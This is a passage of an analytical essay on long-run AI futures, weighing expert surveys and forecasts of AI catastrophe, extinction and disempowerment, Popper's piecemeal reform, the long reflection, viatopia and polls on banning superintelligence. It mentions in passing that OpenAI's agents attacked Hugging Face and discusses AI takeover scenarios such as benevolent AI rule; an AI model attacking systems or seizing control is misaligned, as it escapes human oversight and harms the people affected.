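Economic growth makes shared abundance much more likely if those in control care a little about everyone else, but it does nothing if they don't care at all. If keeping everyone comfortable takes 20% of output today, it would take 2% after output had grown tenfold. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* also says that growth lowers the amount of goodwill people need from an AI or its owners. But someone who cares nothing for other people has no reason to spend even 2% on them, and competition for land and energy could raise the cost again.

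People would depend less on others' goodwill if they owned part of the machines. In the invented country above, AI firms and other businesses keep 2,160 billion dollars in profits after tax. If ordinary households owned half of the shares, they would receive 1,080 billion, far more than the 400 billion the government pays them. If one family owned all the shares, the country could produce just as much, but everyone else would depend on the goodwill of that family or the government.

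Spreading ownership isn't enough by itself. A country could distribute shares widely but still let its president command every police robot, and he could then use them to confiscate the shares. It could also have excellent courts but let people sell their shares, and they could slowly be dispossessed, as in Tegmark's libertarian utopia. The same surveillance tools could help catch murderers under a judge's supervision or sustain the surveillance state in his 1984 scenario.

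It may matter most whether people secure a share of the profits and legal limits on automated force before machines replace them. Workers who can still strike and soldiers who can still refuse orders can demand these things, but once replaced, they lose that leverage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't respond to such problems as they emerge, and for many problems they could. For example, voters can easily change an unfair tax later if elections still work. But whoever controls an automated army may be able to block any correction, and could then make their rule permanent.

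### Jobs and market power in 2026

The evidence so far shows that AI companies are powerful suppliers, but it doesn't show that people have lost their economic influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, which let other software call a model. A fault in one company's models could therefore disrupt many businesses at once. The figure leaves out consumer chatbots and models that businesses run on their own computers. The three companies also compete fiercely, and customers can switch between them, so they have less power than one company with the same 88% would.

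Anthropic's revenue is still small compared with wages. At its third-quarter rate, the company would take in about $67 billion over a year, less than 0.5% of what American workers earn. Its stock market listing in November also lets ordinary investors buy shares, though only if they have savings.

The most detailed figures on jobs come from AI developers, which are the employers most likely to automate early. OpenAI's agents finish many short research tasks without help, but most of the central ideas still come from people. The Mayo Clinic's staff of radiologists, by contrast, is growing, which suggests that AI can add to human work. Neither case is much evidence about clerks or translators, and a few employers can't show what is happening to employment as a whole.

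Experts are worried nonetheless. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which participants could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave "power centralization" and "inequality and unemployment" each more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

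This is less alarming than it sounds because the definition of catastrophe is broad. Financial losses of more than $100 billion, about a third of 1% of annual US output, were enough to qualify, as were more than a million deaths or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent and that the percentages are beliefs, not measured frequencies. An expert who expected AI to cause a bad recession could answer "catastrophic" and still think that people would keep their power.

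Measuring influence directly would give better evidence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Employment and wage data alone could mislead, because wages in their model are still rising shortly before they collapse.

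## How likely do researchers think each extreme is?

Most AI researchers think that a very good outcome and a very bad one are both possible. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked them to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Its example of an extremely good outcome was rapid growth in human flourishing, and its example of an extremely bad one was human extinction.

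*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (published in a journal in October 2025), reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Of all respondents, 64% gave some chance to both extremes.

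The median weight was 10% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave them much more weight. On the chart of mean weights, no class is much above 30%, so the three middle classes together must have received more than half. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey of 524 researchers that used the same five classes. Its median weights, from best to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%. (Medians, unlike means, needn't add up to 100%.)

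### Did concern double in a year?

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, researchers' mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 18.3%, and their median estimate was 10%. The commentator Richard Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

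Concern rose much less between 2023 and 2024 than the median answer to the same question, which doubled from 5% to 10%. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used, about 47% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance in 2023, compared with 51% in 2024. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a shift of four or five percentage points in that share was enough to double the median.

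These answers are also old. The researchers answered 19 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and almost two years before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. It also asked for the same forecast assuming either slow or rapid progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

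The figures in the table are all medians. The scenario figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the overall figures come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of Bloomberg's reporting.

| Catastrophe by | Experts, slow progress | Experts, overall | Experts, rapid progress | Superforecasters, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% |
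| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 2.4% |

Someone who becomes more confident that progress will be rapid, as several forecasters did after METR's report, can move from 5% towards 10% without changing their mind about how dangerous any particular AI is.

The panel expects less of the good outcome than Amodei does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median forecasts for a world of rapid progress. American life expectancy would rise from 79 now to 95 by 2100, while Amodei hopes for about 150. Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall from 2.5 million in 2023 to 500,000 in 2050. Rich economies would grow by 5% in 2050. Developing ones would grow by about 6%, far below Amodei's dream of 20%. People's average rating of their own lives, now 5.44 out of 10,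 would hardly change.

The typical forecast is a healthier, richer version of the present, but a median forecast leaves out less likely outcomes. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that rich economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050.

The experts also doubt that AI will soon matter as much as Hawking thought it could. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they gave on average a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, 24% that it would be comparable to agriculture's, and 11% that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The best or worst event in human history would presumably belong in the last group, though AI could still have an impact that large after 2040.

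### Smaller catastrophes, larger percentages

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave much higher figures for much smaller catastrophes, such as a $100 billion loss. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continues as usual. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

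The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were far less worried about a similar event. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. They gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031, which makes the overall chance of one by 2031 about 16%.

Overlap explains part of the gap, since one cyberattack could belong under several of the 18 headings. The gap probably also arises because people assign more total probability when they consider dangers one at a time. Each danger sounds plausible by itself, and nothing forces the separate answers to be consistent.

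### Individual estimates

Some of the lowest and highest group estimates come from *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the concerned group, all experts in a relevant field, gave 20%.

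Several well-known researchers have recently given figures of 10% or more:

- Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it.
- The head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams put the chance over the same period above 10%, as Insider.gr reports.
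- Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, without a date, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Others avoid numbers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Yudkowsky also declines to give a percentage, though his view is clear from the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alarmed researchers have more reason to speak to reporters than others do, so these statements are a poor guide to what most researchers think.

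### How wording changes the answer

Some of these numbers look inconsistent only because they are about different events. If an AI took permanent control of the world and treated everyone well, as Tegmark's benevolent dictator does, AI Impacts would count it as severe disempowerment. It would not count as mass death in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, because nobody would die. A disease that killed 15% of humanity would count as mass death but would probably not be an existential catastrophe.

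Other differences are harder to justify. In 2023 AI Impacts asked one group how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, and another how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome. Yet the median answer was 5% to the first question and 10% to the second. Chance could explain some of this gap, because different people answered each question and similar shares gave at least 10%, with 47% in the first group and 51% in the second.

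The question's format also seems to affect the answers. Only 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance when dividing 100% among five classes of outcome, but between 41% and 51% gave extinction or disempowerment at least that chance when asked about it directly. The five-way question should have produced the higher figure, because its worst class is at least as broad and respondents had to assume that the machines will exist.

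Members of the public are even easier to sway. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but nobody knows how much that reduces the effect.

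### Who answers, and how much have they thought about it?

In 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 survey invitations and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

People who fear AI may be more likely to answer the survey. Katja Grace, who leads it, defends it in *FAQ*. She says the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, so the result can't be due only to people who were already worried.

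If people who had barely considered the question gave the same median as everyone else, though, respondents may have written 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace says the figures are rough estimates, but she rightly thinks they still disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Researchers can also take existential risk seriously without putting it first. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

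Asking AI systems about the risk adds little evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave an AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their answer matches the researchers' latest median, but Kauk warns that it probably reflects the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts.

### Do low forecasts assume that someone will act?

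Williams's 70% applies only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown, while most of the surveys leave respondents to guess what governments will do. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. Some of its forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity.

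Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 20% without strong rules and 2% with them, and is 80% confident that governments will introduce them. Her overall forecast is 5.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%), close to the panel's median for 2100. If politicians took that figure as proof that rules were unnecessary and didn't introduce them, the risk would be 20% by her estimate. One of Hanania's readers makes the same point about optimistic forecasts in general.

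### A poor record on progress and none on catastrophe

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction. If humanity is still here in 2100, that won't show whether 0.4% or 10% was the better estimate.

Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked, and recent ones have been too cautious. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize mathematics problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and if Alpöge's proof with Claude survives formal scrutiny, AI will have helped to solve one about 14 years before 2040. In spring 2026 the panel's median forecast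 was that, by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

These errors suggest that the rapid-progress forecasts deserve more weight than the panel's overall ones. But the errors don't prove that the same people underestimate catastrophe, because faster progress raises their forecasts of health and wealth as well as of mass death.

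### Do the answers support two extremes?

Disagreement between people can easily be mistaken for uncertainty within one person's mind. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 9%. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, described by Playtech, 9.7% expected AI's long-run effect to be extremely negative. The figures are nearly identical, but the first averages probabilities from respondents who included many optimists, while the second is the share of people who chose that answer when each picked only one.

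Averaging forecasts can make both extremes look likely even when no researcher thinks both are possible. If one researcher is certain of paradise and another is certain of extinction, their average forecast is 50% for each, which matches Hawking's "either the best, or the worst." Individual researchers would support his claim only if they split most of their own probability between the two extremes.

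Murphy and colleagues split the total variance in the forecasts into the average variance within each person's forecast (their own uncertainty) and the variance between people's central estimates (disagreement). Suppose two experts expect AI to score 20 and 60 on a test, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 100 and the variance between them is 400, so disagreement accounts for 80% of the total. In the panel's real forecasts, disagreement accounted for 51% and each person's own uncertainty for 49%. The panel's questions were about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, so the split could be different for forecasts of catastrophe.

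The best evidence about the extremes is still the five-way question from 2023, because each respondent had to spread their probability across all five outcomes. Most gave some weight to both extremes, consistent with Hawking's view that we don't yet know which we will get. But on average they put more than half of their probability on the three outcomes in between, which doesn't fit his claim that it will be "either the best, or the worst".

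That doesn't directly test Dichotomy, because AI Impacts did not ask how close the future would come to the best possible one. "On balance good" could describe anything from a slightly richer version of today to common-sense utopia.

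## Must we choose an outcome before we can steer?

Most surveys and forecasts ask what AI will do to the world. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, objects to asking this as if the future were already settled. He would rather people asked what they want to happen and then tried to bring it about. His argument has four premises:

1. The future is not fixed.
2. What people do now changes how likely each outcome is.
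3. Which action is best depends on which outcome people want.
4. People are unlikely to get an outcome that they have never made their aim.

If all four are true, people should decide which future they want before they try to steer.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper defended something close to the first premise in the 1940s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because new knowledge changes what societies do and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. This shows that the future is unpredictable, but it could still be fixed. The second premise is more plausible for a large government than for a single company whose rivals will go ahead whatever it does. The third is only partly true, because some actions improve the odds for almost everyone.

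The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Tegmark told The World that if you have "no clue what sort of future you're trying to create", you are very unlikely to get it. That may be true, but most people at least know that they want to avoid extinction and tyranny. To show that we must pick one of the twelve scenarios, Tegmark would need to show that this rough idea isn't enough. The historical evidence is mixed. Most children now live to grow up and the climate is warming, though the builders of the first steam engines weren't aiming for either outcome.

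The premise is more convincing if good futures are rare, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think, because people would then be unlikely to reach one by accident. But it would also be easy to misidentify a good future, so people who steered carefully might still steer toward the wrong one.

### Two voters and two policies

An invented example shows when the choice of outcome matters. A country can either build superintelligence soon or prohibit it. Building it soon has a 70% chance of leading to benevolent AI rule and a 30% chance of catastrophe. Prohibiting it has an 80% chance of leading to an egalitarian society without superintelligence and a 20% chance of leading to a surveillance state. Ana cares most about health and plenty, while Ben cares most about people governing themselves.

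| | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of benevolent AI rule | 100 | 30 |
| Value of catastrophe | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the egalitarian society | 40 | 80 |
| Value of the surveillance state | 10 | 10 |
| Expected value of building soon | 70 | 21 |
| Expected value of prohibition | 34 | 66 |

For Ana, building soon is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, and prohibition is worth 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34. She and Ben want opposite policies even though they agree on every probability and on which outcome is worst, so more research on the odds in the example would not settle their disagreement.

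Now suppose safety researchers reduce the chance of catastrophe under "build soon" from 30% to 10%, and the chance of benevolent AI rule rises to 90%. The policy is now worth 90 to Ana and 27 to Ben, so both think it has improved. Anyone who prefers benevolent AI rule to catastrophe would agree, whichever future they like best.

Ben could still have a reason to oppose the research. He would much rather have prohibition, and safer AI might persuade other voters to build. If the research raised the chance that the country builds from 50% to 80%, his overall expectation would fall from 43.5 to 34.8. Safety research is good for both of them only if it doesn't change the country's decision too much.

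Knowing your favourite outcome isn't enough to choose a policy, either. If Ana raised the value she gives the egalitarian society from 40 to 90, benevolent AI rule would still be her favourite, but prohibition would be worth 74 to her and building soon only 70. She needs a rough value for every outcome she might get, including the ones she hopes to avoid.

### Popper's case for fixing one thing at a time

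In a lecture he wrote in 1940, reproduced in full in leontrolski's *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022), Popper attacks an argument much like Tegmark's. According to this argument, rational action needs an aim, and a politician who hasn't settled on a final aim can't tell whether any step leads towards it. Politicians must therefore start with a blueprint of the ideal state.

Popper replies that rebuilding a society takes so long that people's ideals will change before anyone finishes. A step towards the old ideal may then be a step away from the new one. He also knows of no rational method for proving which ideal is right, so he expects planners who disagree to settle the matter by force. Because the rebuilding disrupts many people's lives, the planners have to ignore complaints, including those that would have helped them see what was going wrong.

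He prefers "piecemeal engineering", in which a reformer finds the most urgent evil, changes one institution to reduce it, watches what happens and adjusts. People can agree about suffering more easily than about ideals, because those who suffer can judge for themselves. If a new health insurance scheme fails, the damage is limited and the government can change it.

Popper's warnings about dictators don't apply to Tegmark, who invited the public to say what they wanted. But Popper also argued that ideals change, which is still a problem for Tegmark's approach, and AI could make it worse. Popper expected a planner's successors to lose interest in the plan, whereas an AGI that enforced a constitution forever could keep a mistaken plan in place after everyone who believed in it was gone.

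Tegmark has a strong objection to learning by trial and error. He told The World that people invented fire and then the fire extinguisher, and cars and then seat belts, but that they may get only one chance with nuclear weapons or superhuman AI. Popper defended small reforms because their failures do little damage, so his defence doesn't support experimenting with something that could kill everyone.

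We may also have too little time to learn. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and institutions would still decide at their usual speed. If the last century had gone ten times as fast, about three months would have passed between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima, and the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, thought a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to much riskier decisions.

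A follower of Popper can turn both objections into reasons to go slowly, which doesn't require choosing an outcome first. In the lecture, Popper says engineers can design a whole new machine only because they have already made many small improvements to older ones. Nobody has that experience with superintelligence, so building it would be the sort of sweeping change he called utopian. The piecemeal approach would be to make each increase in AI's abilities small enough that people could recover from a failure. MacAskill likewise told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that slower progress would let researchers learn from one generation of AI how to align the next.

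The approach could still miss a harm that nobody complains about in time, such as the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

It can also be hard to tell whether a change is piecemeal. In his lecture, Popper included Russia among the places where only piecemeal methods had succeeded. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still classed at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his main political books. The collectivisation of Soviet farms led to some 10 million deaths. If Popper could make that mistake, an AI developer can sincerely mistake its next model for a small step.

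### Is it enough to avoid catastrophe?

Bostrom's Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, also doesn't require us to know which future is best, as long as we know which ones to avoid. But an existential catastrophe can be a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and people who disagree about that potential will disagree about what counts as losing it. In the example with Ana and Ben, if each outcome is permanent, the rule leads to different choices depending on what we count as such a loss.

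| What counts as an existential catastrophe | Chance of avoiding one if we build | Chance of avoiding one if we prohibit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The catastrophe under "build soon" and the surveillance state | 70% | 80% |
| Those two and benevolent AI rule | 0% | 80% |
| Those two and a future that never has superintelligence | 70% | 0% |

Two people can follow Maxipok faithfully and still vote on opposite sides if they disagree about where humanity's potential lies. Someone who thinks it lies in humanity governing itself will use the second definition, while someone who thinks it lies in what only superintelligence can achieve will use the third.

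The rule's defenders can reply that many decisions don't depend on these definitions. A treaty against engineered diseases reduces the risk of extinction, which nearly everyone counts as a catastrophe. That is a good reason to use Maxipok to judge such treaties, but it doesn't help Ana and Ben, who disagree about which future to prefer if humanity survives.

### Should humanity think first?

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from existential catastrophes, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020) includes a definition from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, under which this could take tens of thousands of years, perhaps with help from technology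 that improves people's thinking. The bibliography page for Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) lists other suggestions, from centuries (Ord) to perhaps a million years (MacAskill).

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the plan would require something close to a world government. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his argument that many small choices in the same direction add up within a few decades to changes that are too hard to reverse. He thinks preventing such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war. That control would also change people, who might come to see a static world as the right one. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

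In the discussion of Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord says neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology, and he calls that reading a straw man. They would delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people could be confident that the risk was low or unavoidable. Meanwhile, safer tools such as theorem-proving software could help people think.

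This answers Hanson's claim that nearly all change would have to stop. But enforcing even one ban for that long would be very hard. If a worldwide ban on superintelligence had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. Better enforcement would improve those odds, but it would also give governments more of the powers needed for Tegmark's 1984 scenario.

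Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, doubts that a lack of time is the main problem. Dai thinks humans are bad at philosophy without realising how bad, care about status more than they admit, and are easily misled by plausible arguments. People with these faults might reason their way to a terrible conclusion, or stop early because they felt sure they had finished. Dai therefore expects humanity to be secure only after it has corrected most of its faults, while Ord wants it to become secure first.

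Ord accepts most of this and sees Dai's "self-correction" as part of the long reflection. He is hopeful because people have made great moral progress over the past three thousand years without a formal plan. Dai draws hope from the same history, though he finds the progress mysterious.

One of Dai's readers thinks people have become kinder mainly because kindness now requires less sacrifice and is more visible. Rich people can pay for services instead of owning slaves, and television makes it harder for public figures to get away with behaving badly. Most people say they oppose cruelty to animals but still pay for it. If the reader is right, a few more centuries of thought may achieve little. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the campaigners who ended slavery had to defeat owners who still profited from it.

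For AI, the most immediate difficulty is lack of time. Ord says the long reflection was meant to come before superintelligence, but Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Humanity can't spend centuries reflecting first unless someone stops the race.

### Aiming for a place to choose from

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a more general idea: a viatopia, a stage from which a society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education will help. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia.

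MacAskill agrees with Popper that picking a final destination for society is a mistake. Each generation has been confident about its ideal society, and later generations have found those ideals appalling. But he thinks solving problems one by one won't be enough when many huge problems arrive at once, because people will need a way to decide which to solve first.

MacAskill starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which a rational person wants whatever else they want. He then looks for similar goods for whole societies. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well. Many futures should remain possible, people should be able to reflect on their values, better arguments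 should win over time, and nobody should be able to overturn these arrangements easily.

This would let people steer without the knowledge Tegmark asks for. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society shared by humans and trillions of AIs would look like. That is a reason to expect failure under Tegmark's fourth premise, but if MacAskill is right about viatopia, people can aim for the conditions in which they are most likely to find out.

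But the goods on his list can conflict. Developing AI faster would bring abundance sooner but would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. MacAskill criticises the one-problem-at-a-time approach because it doesn't settle whether to speed up or slow down, but his own list doesn't settle this either, because he doesn't specify how much each good counts. Ana and Ben could both endorse every item and still vote for opposite policies.

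He could answer that a society should make the choice that leaves it better able to choose later. That favours caution, because a country that slows down can speed up again, but it may be impossible to get rid of a superintelligence once it is built. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he definitely supports slowing down, or even pausing, when AI reaches roughly human level at AI research. He thinks that period could be the fastest and most dangerous. By then, AI could also help with the work, and governments would have seen more of what it can do.

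This advice is clearer than the list's, but it depends on people being willing to wait. One commenter on the Forethought newsletter worries that there may be little time to consider positive futures, and another worries that the public won't have the will to slow down.

### Could an AI work out what we would want?

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI could do the reflecting, an idea he called "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. If you ask for the left box because you think it contains a diamond, but the AI knows the diamond is in the right box, your extrapolated wish is for the right box. Working out what you would want after a thousand years of moral growth is much harder.

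Several people in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* raise a problem that would affect any such procedure. Everything people learn changes how they understand what they learn next, so someone who read Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy might end up with different values from someone who did the reverse. Unfamiliar situations make this worse. A teenager may be certain that she wants to be a doctor because it would please her parents, train for ten years, and discover in her first month on the job that she hates it. She can change careers, but people couldn't reverse their choice after an AI had rebuilt the galaxy to suit a mistaken idea of what they wanted.

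A more radical objection in the same discussion is that people have no "true values" for very unfamiliar situations and make them up when they get there. If that is right, the AI would be choosing one of many possible answers for us rather than discovering what we want.

Another commenter replies that several answers could be acceptable. A good procedure should reject slavery and cults, but it may not matter exactly how libertarian the resulting society is. Yudkowsky's requirement of agreement also helps, because the AI would have little authority to act if it extrapolated each person in many different ways and the results disagreed. But the AI might then find almost no agreement, and people would have to make the hard decisions they had hoped to avoid.

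The method also depends on solving alignment first, since the AI must carry out the procedure honestly. Even then, people would struggle to check the AI's answer, because the improved people it claimed to represent would not exist. Someone must also decide what counts as improving a person, and that decision already favours some futures over others.

### Is keeping options open a choice?

MacAskill uses "lock-out" to mean fixing an open-ended process in place so that nobody can lock in an outcome. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gives the US Constitution as an example, because at its best it protects free speech and lets the country experiment and adapt. His example for the future is a rule against settling other star systems before 2100. The first settlers might gain a lead that nobody could overcome, and he thinks humanity isn't ready to decide who should own space.

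He accepts that such a rule is itself a big decision. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also pointed out that if it is easy to make things permanent, people can protect an open-ended process, but someone else can lock in an outcome. If it is hard, the outcome stays open, but someone could overthrow the process. The 2100 rule at least has an end date, though a government with the power to enforce it might also be able to extend it.

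Keeping options open also favours some people's preferred futures. A country that prohibits superintelligence can build it later, while one that builds it may never be able to go back. A cautious government will therefore prohibit it for now, which is what Ben wanted anyway. If Ana is 80, she may die before the government decides, and she would lose the option she cares about most even though humanity still had it.

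### What is waiting worth?

We can also use the invented figures to put a value on waiting. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana's values are right and a 50% chance that Ben's are, and that points on their two scales are comparable. Building now is worth 45.5 points on average, and permanent prohibition is worth 50. If the government could find out who was right before choosing, it would get 70 half the time and 66 the other half, an average of 68. Finding out first is therefore worth 18 points.

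Waiting also has dangers, such as a nuclear war or a secret project to build superintelligence. If a disaster during the wait would reduce the value of the future to 0, waiting is better than choosing now only if the chance of disaster is below about 26%. That assumes the government eventually finds the right answer. If Dai is right about human reasoning and the government identified the right values only three times in four, waiting would be worth only about 8 points, and the chance of disaster would have to be below about 14%.

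These figures leave out what people lose through delay, and the size of that loss depends on whose interests count. Ord estimates in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing a significant fraction of its possible future. If all future people count equally, we would therefore lose almost nothing by reflecting for a thousand years. But everyone alive today would be dead long before the reflection ended, so on a person-affecting view they would lose everything superintelligence could have done for them.

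The two views can agree on a short delay, since Bostrom found that waiting a few years is often best even for people alive now if it makes AI safer, but they can't agree on a period of reflection lasting centuries. Anyone who proposes one has to decide first how much future people count, which is one of the main questions the reflection is supposed to answer.

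## Which outcome do people want, and who decides?

In August 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tegmark helped found, put a survey online to go with *Life 3.0*. It asked people which of his twelve scenarios they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. Tegmark presented answers from the first 14,866 people who took it.

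The institute published the answers as charts and planned to update them as more people took part. The charts are poor evidence of what humanity wants, because the respondents volunteered, and many had presumably read the book or already followed the institute's work.

The answers may also have depended on which description people read. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each scenario in a sentence or two. Conn describes reversion as a return to life before technology "in the style of the Amish", and leaves out the disease that kills more than 98% of humanity in Tegmark's version. She mentions that most people in the benevolent dictator scenario view the AI's rule as a good thing, which comes close to recommending it.

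A list of favourites also leaves out second choices. Someone whose favourite is the egalitarian utopia might accept a gatekeeper or hate the idea, and such differences can determine which scenario would win a vote.

### Should anyone build superintelligence?

Polls of more representative samples have asked the simpler question of whether anyone should build superintelligence. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran the institute's own poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which asked 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025 about "superhuman AI", its term for superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible,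 according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

The institute adds the first two groups together and reports that 64% oppose superhuman AI under present conditions. It could just as accurately have reported that only 30% reject it outright. The institute isn't a neutral sponsor, since it released the poll alongside a statement it had organised calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Respondents read a description that gave both sides of the argument. But they also read that, according to many researchers, superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have alarmed people who had never thought about the subject.

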